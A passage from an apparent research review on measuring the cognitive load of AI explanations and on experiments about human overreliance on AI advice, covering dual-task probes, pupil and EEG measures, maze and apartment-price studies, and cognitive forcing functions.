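The first two results are good evidence that the GAM was more demanding, since people studied it for longer and still remembered less. The ratings did not show this difference, perhaps because each person saw only one chart, whereas Lage's participants rated many rule sets and could compare them.

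But people answered questions about price changes best with the GAM. They could read the price at two points off a curve, while with a bar they had to multiply a weight by the size of the change. One participant complained that the multipliers left them to do much of the maths. Abdul and colleagues conclude that explanations with lower load help people form more accurate mental models. Their memory results support this, but their price-change results don't. A developer who chose the chart with the shortest reading time could have picked the linear model, which was the least useful for working out how to raise a house's value.

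NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI* reports that Brian Lim, who co-wrote COGAM, thought it important to test how well people remembered and could apply the explanations, as well as how easily they read them. Without the memory and application tests, the linear model would have looked better than it was.

The participants were also unusually good at reading charts. Only 21% of the 1,858 people who attempted the main study passed its screening test, which required a score of at least 80%. Most people on an online panel might have found all three charts difficult, and Abdul and colleagues suggest giving them simple text instead.

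How long people take to read an explanation the first time may matter little if they use it repeatedly. *Incremental XAI* (2024) criticises COGAM for optimising one explanation at a time and neglecting people's ability to build up knowledge. A COGAM chart applies to every house, so an estate agent might spend several minutes learning it and then use it for months. Someone selling one house would benefit much less from the same effort.

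### Fast answers that are wrong

The main weakness of response time is that a fast answer can mean either that the explanation was easy or that the person took a shortcut, so researchers have to consider time and accuracy together. A simple way to combine them is to divide the average time by the proportion of correct answers. The table compares two invented explanations and a person who guesses on yes-or-no questions.

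| | Time per question | Correct | Time ÷ proportion correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 30 seconds | 90% | 33.3 |
| Explanation B | 24 seconds | 60% | 40.0 |
| Guessing | 3 seconds | 50% | 6.0 |

Over 100 questions, people take 3,000 seconds with A and get 90 right, while with B they take 2,400 seconds and get 60 right. They answer faster with B but spend more time per correct answer, 40 seconds compared with 33.3 for A.

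The last row shows a flaw in this score. Someone who guesses gets the best result by far, because half of all guesses on yes-or-no questions are right. Researchers can correct for this by measuring how far accuracy exceeds chance, as a fraction of the possible improvement. This fraction is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The corrected scores are 37.5 for A and 120 for B, and the guesser has no valid score.

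Even the corrected score uses a fixed trade-off between time and errors, much as Paas and van Merrienboer's efficiency formula does between effort and performance. An explanation that led to B's accuracy in 7.5 seconds would match A's score of 37.5, despite causing four times as many errors. Reporting time and accuracy separately lets readers decide how much each matters for their purpose.

Lage and colleagues reduced the problem of guessing by analysing only the times for correct answers, though these still include lucky guesses. Excluding wrong answers can also hide some of the effect of complexity on response time. If slow readers make more mistakes on the hardest rule sets, more of their times are excluded, and the average time for those rule sets comes out too low.

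People can take shortcuts more easily when an AI system has already recommended an answer. In the study by Wang and others, people spent less time on visual puzzles when they saw the AI's reasoning as a graph instead of text, but they corrected fewer of its errors.

Slow answers are as ambiguous as high effort ratings. If accuracy stays the same, the extra time probably brought no benefit, at least for that task. If accuracy improves, people may have used the time well. Rong and colleagues list completion time among the measures of how well people and AI systems work together, but a shorter time is an improvement only if decisions stay as good.

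Researchers can also control time instead of just recording it. If everyone has 30 seconds with an explanation, nobody can compensate for a higher load by reading longer, so differences in load should appear as differences in accuracy. Repeating the test with 15 and 60 seconds would show whether one explanation is better for people in a hurry and another for people with more time.

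## Secondary tasks and body signals

Response time measures how long people spent on an explanation, but not how much of their working memory it occupied. Someone may take 40 seconds because the explanation is hard or because she reads slowly. In a dual-task study, participants do a second, unrelated task while they use the explanation. The more working memory the explanation takes up, the less is left for the second task, and the worse they should do on it.

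### Reacting to a probe

The second task is often a probe. For example, a tone sounds at random moments and the participant presses a key as fast as she can. *Distribution of Cognitive Load in Web Search* (2010) gives reaction time and the number of missed probes as the standard measures. In the invented results below, the same people responded to a tone alone and while using two kinds of explanation to answer questions about an AI system.

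| | Reaction time | Missed probes | Correct answers about the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 450 ms | 1% | – |
| Viewing examples | 500 ms | 4% | 80% |
| Reading rules | 560 ms | 4% | 80% |

Examples slowed people's reactions by 50 ms and rules by 110 ms. People answered the questions equally well with both, so the 60 ms difference suggests that the rules took up more working memory. The rules weren't necessarily 2.2 times as demanding, because part of each delay may come from simply doing two tasks at once. If listening for a tone during any other task, however easy, adds 40 ms, then the examples account for only 10 ms and the rules for 70 ms, a ratio of seven to one. The difference is 60 ms either way, so it is safer to subtract the delays than to divide them.

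The last column matters because people choose how to divide their attention. If they had answered 90% of the questions correctly with rules, they might have reacted slowly because they found the rules useful and concentrated on them. If they had answered only 70% correctly, they would have done worse on both tasks, which would be stronger evidence of load. Someone who cared mainly about the tones could react in 460 ms with either explanation and get most of the questions wrong.

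Esmaeili Bijarsari (2021), in *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations*, repeats the advice to tell participants which task has priority, because otherwise they may trade one off against the other. *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024) did this in a study of remote control, where participants tapped a memorised rhythm but knew that steering always took priority.

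### What has to stay the same

Apart from differences in load, the probe should interfere equally with both explanations. A light flashing in the corner of the screen would be unsuitable if rules kept people's eyes on the text for longer, because people would miss the light simply by looking elsewhere. A tone avoids this problem, but a spoken word might interfere more with reading rules than with looking at photographs.

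With practice, people get faster at pressing a key and eventually do it without thinking. *Assessing Cognitive Load on Web Search Tasks* (2010) tried to prevent this with a small pop-up window that appeared every 15 to 29 seconds and stayed for 5 to 9 seconds, using colour names and coloured fonts so that people had to think about each pop-up. A probe that is too easy may not reveal changes in effort. According to *A Clinical Paradigm for Listening Effort Assessment in Middle-Aged Listeners*, pressing a button when a red rectangle appeared showed little or no change in listening effort, while judging the meaning of nouns was more sensitive. As with effort ratings, half the participants should start with each explanation.

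Even a well-designed probe has drawbacks. *Development and Validation of Two Instruments* points out that a second task disturbs the first and adds load of its own, and that people with a large working memory may cope with both easily. Like a single effort rating, a second task can't separate the kinds of load.

### Holding a pattern in memory

A memory task can replace reacting to probes. Participants memorise some digits or a pattern, use the explanation, and then recall what they memorised. More recall mistakes indicate a higher load from the explanation. This method doesn't need precise timing, so it seems well suited to online panels.

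*Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023) used pattern recall as a secondary task for online participants who solved probability problems presented in different formats. Recall did not reveal any differences in load between the formats, even after the analysis accounted for people's working memory capacity. The pattern may have been too easy, or participants may have written it down, which a researcher would notice in a laboratory.

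The paper suggests adjusting the difficulty to each person's ability, or using a task that people can't make easier by writing things down. In an earlier study by Borgo and others, for instance, participants watched words move across the screen and picked out the names of fruits.

### Making people busy on purpose

Researchers can measure load by looking at performance on the memory task. They can also use the same task to impose load, then look at performance on the main task to see whether an explanation still helps a busy person. The invented results below show the share of correct decisions.

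| | Without explanation | With explanation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to remember | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Seven digits to remember | 65% | 66% | 1 point |

The explanation helps people who can give it their full attention but hardly helps people who are busy. This difference doesn't measure how much load the explanation causes, because the busy people may have tried to use it and run out of working memory, or they may have ignored it.

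*The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) describes some limits of memory tasks in research on cooperation. The task may interact with the decision, which could easily happen if people had to remember digits while reading SHAP values. Researchers typically keep people who forgot the digits in the analysis, because dropping them would leave an unrepresentative group. A memory task can only reduce careful thinking, so it can't show what people would do if they thought harder than usual.

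Time pressure is another way to keep people busy. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), participants acted as doctors and chose medicines for as many sick aliens as they could during a shift. An AI recommended a medicine and explained the recommendation by showing an intermediate symptom that led to it. Participants saw the recommendation and explanation either before or after making their own first decision. The explanation could save people a step of reasoning, so it might be worth reading even in a hurry.

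Memory tasks and time pressure simulate different situations. A person holding seven digits in mind has time to read the whole explanation but less capacity to think about it, while a person with ten seconds left may not finish reading it.

### Signals from the body

Researchers can also record physical signs of effort while people use an explanation, without giving them anything extra to do.

| Signal | Usual sign of higher load | What else can change it |
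|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Wider pupils | Screen brightness, familiarity with the task |
| Fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) | Longer fixations | Interest, how much there is to read at that spot |
| Saccades (quick jumps between fixations) | More jumps | Layout, length of the text |
| EEG (electrical activity at the scalp) | More theta and less alpha activity | Blinks, muscle movement, drowsiness |

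People can't widen their pupils at will, so they can't exaggerate their effort as they could in a questionnaire. But light from a screen can easily change pupil size too, and *Translation directionality and the Inhibitory Control Model* mentions using a light meter to deal with this. Pupil size also doesn't change linearly with load, as *Pupillometry and Brain Dynamics for Cognitive Load in Working Memory* (2026) notes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues designed a study of 15 people, *Pupil Response in Visual Tracking Tasks* (2024), around the hypothesis that pupils widen as a task gets harder but shrink again past a certain level of difficulty. If that is right, a very confusing explanation and a fairly easy one could produce the same pupil size.

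### Explanations drawn over photographs

A laboratory study in Montreal used pupil size to compare visual explanations. Hudon and others published preliminary results in 2021. Karran, Demazure and colleagues published a fuller analysis, along with an online experiment, in *Designing for Confidence* (2022).

In the laboratory, 19 people went through 60 trials, each showing a photograph, a network's classification and a visual explanation. The explanation was a cloud of points, a heat map or an outline, drawn either over the photograph or on a black background. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that the system would classify similar pictures correctly. The team measured pupil size as a percentage change from the same person's baseline while looking at a neutral image, so a pupil that widened from 3.00 to 3.15 mm would count as a 5% increase.

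Cognitive load, estimated from pupil size, was lower when the explanation was overlaid on the photograph (p < .001). Karran's team thinks this is because people did not have to mentally match the marked regions to the photograph.

A black background could also darken the screen and widen people's pupils without any difference in load. The team checked this with a light sensor and found no significant difference between the six kinds of explanation (p = .621). But *Designing for Confidence* reports sensor readings of 1.59 lux for the idle screen and 1.61 to 1.67 for the explanations. The sensor may not have been sensitive enough to detect differences that affect the eye.

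Hudon and others had reported that higher cognitive load was associated with lower confidence in the AI system. Karran and colleagues tested whether drawing explanations over the photograph raised confidence by reducing load. They found no significant effect through load and concluded that load alone does not explain the change in confidence.

Nineteen people are too few to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the effect through cognitive load runs from −0.885 to 0.408. In the online experiment, which had 206 usable participants, explanations drawn over the photograph raised confidence by 0.46 points overall. The laboratory result is therefore consistent with load explaining most of a difference that size or none of it.

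The heat map on a black background also produced low load. Hudon's team suggested that it was so abstract that people made a snap judgement and stopped trying. If so, a small pupil, like a low effort rating, may mean either that the explanation was easy to understand or that the person gave up on it.

### Where people look

Eye movements mainly show how people distribute their attention, and only indirectly how hard they are thinking. According to *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), longer fixations indicate that something is difficult to process, while more saccades indicate searching and re-reading. A ten-line rule will attract more fixations than a two-line rule just because it has more words, so researchers need to compare explanations of similar length or divide fixation counts by the number of words.

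Some recent studies use eye tracking to measure attention instead of load. *When recommendations are explainable* (2026) varied whether explanations covered a single recommendation, the recommender system in general, or both, and whether they included illustrations. It tested whether visual attention accounts for the effect of explanations on understanding and trust. Eye tracking can also show whether people looked at an explanation at all, which a low effort rating can't.

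However, people don't necessarily value the explanations they look at. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* found no correlation between how often physicians' gaze rested on AI explanations and how they rated those explanations.

### Recording brain activity

EEG measures small voltages with electrodes on the scalp. As people use more working memory, slow theta waves (about 4 to 7 cycles per second) usually get stronger at the front of the head, and alpha waves (about 8 to 12) get weaker further back. Researchers often combine the two:

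workload index = frontal theta power / parietal alpha power.

If theta rises from 6 to 7 and alpha falls from 4 to 3.5, the index rises from 1.5 to 2.0. Alpha is strongest when people rest with their eyes closed, so a drowsy participant may get a low score on a difficult task. Blinks and facial movements also produce voltages, which researchers have to filter out.

Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, recruited 45 people and analysed data from 34. Participants identified objects in noisy pictures, then saw an AI's answer, with or without a Grad-CAM heat map, and decided again. The AI was right 80% of the time. The team used EEG to classify each person's decisions as high or low load, and these classifications matched the difficulty of the pictures (hard or easy) 79% of the time.

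People accepted wrong advice much more often when load was high, and heat maps made no significant difference at either load level. Zhang's team measured load using EEG from before the AI's answer appeared, so the load came from the picture. The study therefore shows how people use explanations when a decision is demanding, but it doesn't measure how demanding the explanations themselves are. The team also recorded EEG while people looked at the AI's advice, and those recordings could in principle be used to measure that.

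*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) compared specialists' cognitive load with and without an explanation. Eleven experts and ten students saw an AI's proposals for keeping aircraft apart. In one condition they saw only the proposed routes, and in the other they also saw a heat map of which changes of course would be safe or dangerous. The workload index was lower with the heat map (p = .034), and the effect was about the same for experts and students.

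This is weak evidence that the explanation reduced load, because the team also tested three other outcomes and the result would not be significant after a strict correction for four tests. Judging by the published sums of squares, about 93% of the variation in the index came from differences between people. With 21 participants, comparing a group that had heat maps with one that didn't would therefore have had almost no chance of detecting a difference. Each person needed to see both versions, as they did here.

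### Why there are so few studies

Most research on the cognitive load of AI explanations relies on questionnaires. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes mostly self-reports, with the exception of COGAM, which combined reading time, memory tests and ratings. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* notes that studies of AI users have rarely used eye tracking. Studies that measure the load of an AI explanation with a secondary task are particularly hard to find, although the method needs only a keyboard. This may be partly because researchers have no standard secondary task to use. Esmaeili Bijarsari found that most research teams design their own and rarely explain their choice.

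Pupil size and EEG are hard to use mainly because they require equipment and in-person testing, usually one person at a time. If 20 people each see two explanations, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if it is at least about two thirds of the standard deviation of the individual differences. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with the same probability would take about 200 people. If each session lasted an hour and a half, the upper limit that Cartocci's team set, testing them would take about 300 hours in the laboratory.

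The equipment also limits what researchers can test. Zhang and colleagues had to give people exactly six seconds for each decision, ask them to move as little as possible and avoid tasks with text. Under those conditions, they could not have tested written rules or a language model's reasoning. Only six of the 34 people they analysed were women, and they think the conductive gel discouraged women from volunteering.

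### Agreement with self-reports

Too few studies of AI explanations have used both kinds of measure to show whether the two agree. Karran's participants rated their confidence but not their effort. Cartocci and colleagues asked controllers how the tool would affect their work, including whether it would make it easier, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions (p = .620). In interviews, experts worried that the heat map would clutter their displays. That seems to conflict with the lower workload index, but nobody asked the controllers how demanding each version was.

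The closest comparison is *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, which studied labels that tell news readers a journalist used AI but don't explain an AI system's output. One-line labels led to longer fixations and more saccades, but pupil size and scores on the NASA-TLX questionnaire didn't differ significantly. The agreement between those two measures is limited, because both could have missed a small difference. The eye movements may reflect closer scrutiny of the article without much extra load.

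Disagreement between the measures wouldn't show which was wrong. A final rating sums up the whole task, while pupil size and EEG change from moment to moment, so a short struggle with one confusing chart might appear in the recording but not in the rating. Body signals aren't always more sensitive, though. Esmaeili Bijarsari cites a 2011 comparison by Chen and others in which objective measures were worse than self-reports at detecting small changes in load.

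## Experiments that change how much effort an explanation takes

To find out whether an explanation that takes less effort leads to better decisions, researchers have to change the effort on purpose and record what people decide, because even a reliable measure of cognitive load can't show this. One team made an AI's advice easier or harder to check, another showed or hid the workings of a model, and a third made people think before they saw the advice. These experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used simulated AI systems or simple formulas, so they are evidence about people rather than about current systems.

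### When checking is worth the effort

By 2022, several studies had found that explanations didn't stop people from accepting wrong advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this isn't inevitable, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Their account goes as follows:

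- People can accept the AI's advice, check it, or do the task alone.
- Accepting takes almost no effort, but people then bear the cost of the AI's mistakes.
- Checking takes effort but catches mistakes.
- People choose whatever seems to offer the most benefit for its cost, often without consciously working it out.

An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if it makes checking cheap enough to change the choice.

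The paper states this in words, but an invented example shows how it works. Suppose a person earns 50 cents for each correct answer and believes that the AI is right 80% of the time. If she accepts every suggestion, she earns an average of 0.8 × 50 = 40 cents per answer. If checking always leads her to the right answer, she earns 50 cents, so checking gains her 10 cents. She will check if she minds the effort less than she would mind losing 10 cents. In general, checking is worthwhile if

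effort of checking < (1 − p) × reward,

where p is how often she thinks the AI is right.

| Task | Effort of checking | Worth it for 10 cents? |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze, suggestion only | 3 cents | Yes |
| Small maze, clear explanation | 2 cents | Yes |
| Large maze, suggestion only | 25 cents | No |
| Large maze, confusing explanation | 20 cents | No |
| Large maze, clear explanation | 5 cents | Yes |

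She would check the small maze with or without the explanation, but the large maze only if the explanation is clear. If the reward rose to $2, she would gain 40 cents by checking and would check every maze.

If the AI improved to 95% accuracy, checking would gain her only 2.5 cents, so she would stop checking large mazes. She would then accept all of the AI's mistakes on them, which makes sense for her but may not for anyone else. A loan officer, for example, doesn't suffer the consequences of wrongly rejecting an applicant.

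### Mazes with a suggested exit

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account on 731 people from Prolific. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was normally right for 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot studies. The mazes were small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50).

Some people saw only the AI's suggestion, while others also saw its route, either as a highlighted line through the maze or as written directions ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

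The paper reports its estimates on the scale of its statistical model, presumably log odds, since one estimate is a difference of 3.97 and two proportions can't differ by more than 1. The table converts the estimates to odds ratios. A ratio of 0.18 means that if half the people in the second condition accepted wrong advice, about 15% would do so in the first.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for accepting wrong advice | 95% interval |
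|---|---|---|
| Small mazes: highlighted route or suggestion only | 0.85 | 0.11 to 5.4 |
| Medium mazes: highlighted route or suggestion only | 0.40 | 0.12 to 1.4 |
| Large mazes: highlighted route or suggestion only | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.41 |
| Large mazes: highlighted route or written directions | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.50 |
| Large mazes: bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per correct answer | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.66 |

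For large mazes, highlighted routes clearly reduced overreliance on the AI, and the result was the same in a second group of people. Written directions contained the same information, but people who had them did no better than people who saw only the AI's suggestion. Higher pay also made people more careful, and all of these results fit the account.

The evidence that explanations help *more* on harder tasks is weaker. The interval for small mazes is wide enough that highlighted routes could have helped as much on small mazes as on large ones. Judging by the published intervals, the difference between the two effects is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

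In a small follow-up, the AI's line turned blue after it went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that there may be no minimum level of overreliance. But even if one person in ten sometimes missed the blue line, about a fifth of groups of 15 would include no such person. A program that can detect when to turn the line blue can also detect that the AI is wrong, so a developer who had one would correct the answer instead of marking the error.

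### Putting a price on an explanation

The team also measured how much people valued the explanations, using a method from research on mental effort. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with the suggestion and an explanation for 50. The number of credits offered with the explanation was supposed to go down each time they chose it and up each time they turned it down. After five choices, the credits a person was willing to give up for the explanation showed how much they valued it.

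People paid about 19 credits more for highlighted routes than for written directions, and about 17 more for highlighted routes in medium mazes than in small ones. They valued the easier explanation more, and it was also the one that had helped other participants catch mistakes. Paying is a more demanding test of preference than a survey, and these people had already used the explanations, though 19 credits were worth only about 2 cents.

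The amounts are probably less reliable than the ranking. Under the printed formula, someone who picks the explanation twice in a row is offered 25 credits and then 37.5, so the explanation's price falls when it should rise. If the team used this formula, the results understate how much the people who most wanted the explanation would have paid.

### What counts as cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues first tried to test their account on questions about Wikipedia articles, using one paragraph for the easy version and five for the hard one. They saw no large effect, stopped both studies well short of the planned number of participants, and did not report the figures. They think the hard version was too easy, because many people skimmed the text for keywords.

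That may be right, but whenever an explanation fails to help, researchers can defend the account by saying that the explanation didn't make checking easy enough. To avoid this circular reasoning, they need to measure the effort of checking separately, for instance by timing people who have to check every suggestion.

The earlier explanations may instead have failed because they told people little they didn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two older studies to check whether the explanations gave people useful new information. They added almost none in a study of sentiment in reviews, but all three kinds of explanation improved decisions in a study of fake reviews. Highlighted words may do nothing for sentiment, however easy they are to read, because people can already see which words are positive.

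Most explanation methods also reveal less about whether an answer is right than a route through a maze does. People can check a maze answer by checking whether the route is possible. A SHAP chart shows which features raised a predicted risk, but a person can understand the chart perfectly and still not know whether the prediction is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such methods.

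People may also skip checks because others do. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), simulated people copied the habits of those around them, and making checks easier was not enough to stop overreliance from spreading. Making checks visible to others worked much better. The simulation had no human participants, so it only suggests what researchers might test.

### House prices with visible weights

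*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that people can understand a model better and still be worse at noticing its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model that added a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

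The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the model's presentation differed between groups.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what a model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw a model with two visible weights guessed its predictions most accurately. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because it priced ordinary apartments better than they did.

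The team then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued the two extra bathrooms at $700,000, which made its prediction far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this less than people who couldn't (p = .003). The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels. Judging by the test statistics, the effect was modest, about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

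A forward simulation test would therefore have favoured visible weights, even though showing them made people slightly worse at catching a serious mistake. Ratings were also of little help. In the first experiment, people were more confident in the two-feature model with visible weights than in the eight-feature model with hidden weights, but they did not follow it more closely. The second experiment did not reproduce the difference in confidence.

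### Testing the information-overload explanation

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. They also thought people who could see the weights may have stayed close to the model's inflated price because they had just worked it out and written it down. People who couldn't see the weights tended to guess lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout.

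In a third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. This time, visible weights did not make people significantly worse at correcting mistakes. Perhaps they had already noticed the bathrooms or stayed close to their own first estimate.

The fourth experiment separated the two causes. The team no longer asked people to guess the model's prediction, and showed half of them a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model for both unusual apartments (p < .001). With the message, the difference was no longer significant for either (p = .996 and p = .101).

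This is good evidence that attention matters, but weaker evidence of overload. The message also told people to consider the unusual layout, so it could have helped those who had noticed the bathrooms but trusted the model's arithmetic. The team did not measure load with ratings, response times or a secondary task.

The results for different numbers of weights also cast doubt on the overload explanation. Eight visible weights should overload people more than two, which are not much to take in, but the team found that the number of features had no strong effect on how well people corrected mistakes. Eight visible weights did lead to the worst performance on ordinary apartments, so overload may explain that result better than it explains the missed mistakes.

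The maze results suggest another reading. Visible weights made it easy to confirm that the model had followed its own formula, but no easier to check whether the formula suited a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. If so, an explanation can reduce the effort of a check that doesn't show whether the prediction is sound.

### Making people think before they see advice

Instead of making explanations easier, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, made it harder to accept advice without thinking. They call such designs cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses serve the same purpose. They compared three of them:

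- People had to click a button to see the AI's advice.
- People had to decide first and could then change their answer.
- People had to wait 30 seconds for the advice.

The analysis included 199 people from Mechanical Turk. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, showing how much carbohydrate each swap would save. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the ingredient people were supposed to replace. Two simpler designs showed the advice immediately, one with a warning when the AI was unsure.

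The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people accepted its choice of ingredient 64% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing design (p = .003). But people using a forcing design also seem to have rejected more good advice, so their overall accuracy was about the same. They also caught far fewer errors than people who had no AI.

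Vasconcelos and colleagues think forcing designs work by making it take more time or effort to rely on the AI. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds saves little time by not thinking, and someone who has already worked out her own answer needs little extra effort to compare it with the AI's.

### Were the better designs really less popular?

Buçinca and colleagues write that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) restates this as a trade-off between better decisions and ease of use. The average ratings, on a five-point scale, support only a weaker version of this claim.

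| Rating | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use the system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusts the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Only the complexity ratings differed significantly between the forcing designs and the simpler ones. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other in ratings or results, so it's unclear which was the most effective or the least popular.

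Most of the evidence for the stronger claim is correlational. People who trusted or liked a system more did worse when the AI was wrong, but as in Pafla's study, this may partly reflect how suspicious people were, not just which design they saw.

A preference survey here would have shown a slight lead for the simpler designs, or no difference, and missed a 16-point drop in overreliance. In the maze study, however, people valued the explanations that helped them most. This is probably because highlighted routes helped people catch mistakes with less effort, while forcing designs helped them catch mistakes by requiring more effort. Preference surveys will tend to favor the worse design when the better one is less convenient.

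The load scores would also have misled researchers. People rated the forcing designs and the simpler ones almost equally difficult, yet used the AI's advice quite differently in the two. People who worked without the AI found the task hardest and did best on the meals the AI got wrong.

Highlighted routes reduced the effort needed to check, which made people more likely to do it. Forcing designs were meant to increase the effort people chose to spend. A load score doesn't separate the effort a task requires from the effort people choose to spend, so researchers also need to know how often people accepted wrong advice.

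### People who like to think

If mental effort is a burden, it should be less of one for people who enjoy it. Researchers measure this enjoyment with questionnaires on need for cognition, which include statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". According to *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), earlier research found that people with a higher need for cognition rely less on wrong advice.

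Buçinca and colleagues found something more complicated. They split participants at the median score and looked at meals where the AI was wrong.

| | Higher need for cognition: immediate advice | Higher: forcing designs | Lower need for cognition: immediate advice | Lower: forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
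| Made a different mistake | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |

People who liked thinking accepted wrong advice more often than the others did. But the others were no better at finding the right ingredient and mostly made different mistakes. A low rate of overreliance can therefore result from confusion rather than careful judgment.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing designs mainly benefited people who like thinking, and warn that the designs could widen the gap between them and other people. This conclusion depends on results from the full task, which required picking both the right ingredient and the best replacement. On that task, people who like thinking improved from 2% to 11% and the others from 3% to 6%. Judging by the published standard errors, the difference between these two gains could easily be due to chance. For picking the right ingredient alone, the two groups had similar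 gains of 21 and 17 points.

The people who liked thinking also trusted the forcing designs less than the simpler ones and were less keen to use them, while the others rated the two kinds about equally. This is surprising if people dislike the forcing designs because of the effort they take. Perhaps people who already like to think resent being forced to.

Results from other studies are inconsistent. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that need for cognition, or how much a person likes thinking, changed how much explanations helped in large mazes. An unplanned analysis of medium mazes suggested that explanations were less helpful to people with a high need for cognition, perhaps because they would have checked anyway. Cau and Spano found almost no link between need for cognition and difficulty ratings in their own loan study. They cite a 2019 study by Millecamp and others in which explanations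 of music recommendations made people with a low need for cognition more confident and people with a high one less confident.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), need for cognition did not predict whether people used AI for a task (p = .50), but their general attitude to AI did (p < .001). Deciding whether to use AI is different from deciding whether to check its advice, but this result is another reason not to expect one personality score to explain how people use AI.

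Forcing designs don't always work either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. They worked especially poorly for people with a low need for cognition, which supports Buçinca's warning better than the meal data do.

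## Predicting human answers without asking people

Researchers had to recruit hundreds of people to find out what highlighted routes and forcing designs do, and each new design requires a new study. A team that tests 20 explanation methods on three networks, with ten photographs each and five ratings per explanation, needs 3,000 ratings. Each additional method requires another 150, ideally from the same kind of people. If the participants have to be doctors, the team may not be able to recruit enough of them to run the study.

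Three teams have therefore tried to predict what people would say or do:

- Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, trained a model called the PASTA score to predict how people would rate explanations of image classifiers. The AAAI conference published their paper in March 2026.
- Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, had a language model play the part of a user and forecast NASA-TLX workload ratings.
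- Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, built CoXAM, a simulation of how a person remembers an explanation, reasons with it and answers questions about the AI system.

The three predict different outcomes. PASTA predicts opinions, Synthetic TLX predicts cognitive load, and CoXAM predicts demonstrated understanding.

### Learning from 633,000 ratings

Kazmierczak's team used 20 methods, including LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, to explain how networks had classified 1,000 photographs. Fourteen methods drew heat maps. The other six listed concepts, such as "wheel" and "headlight", that had influenced the network.

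Five people rated each of about 21,100 explanations from 1 to 5 on six questions. The questions included whether the explanation matched how they would explain the class themselves, whether they could trust it and whether it was easy to understand.

The ratings came from only 24 annotators, who all lived in India and were between 19 and 37 years old. The team first taught them about deep learning and explanation methods. The totals imply that each annotator rated about 4,400 explanations, although the paper reports 147.

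The PASTA score feeds the photograph, with the heat map drawn over it, into a vision-language model, which turns pictures and text into lists of numbers. Explanations that list concepts go in as a sentence. A small network then predicts a human rating from these numbers and the class label.

The table compares how well the best version of the score and a single annotator predict the most common answer among the five annotators.

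| | PASTA score | One annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, "matches my own explanation" | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |
| Rank correlation, "matches my own explanation" | 0.50 | 0.84 |
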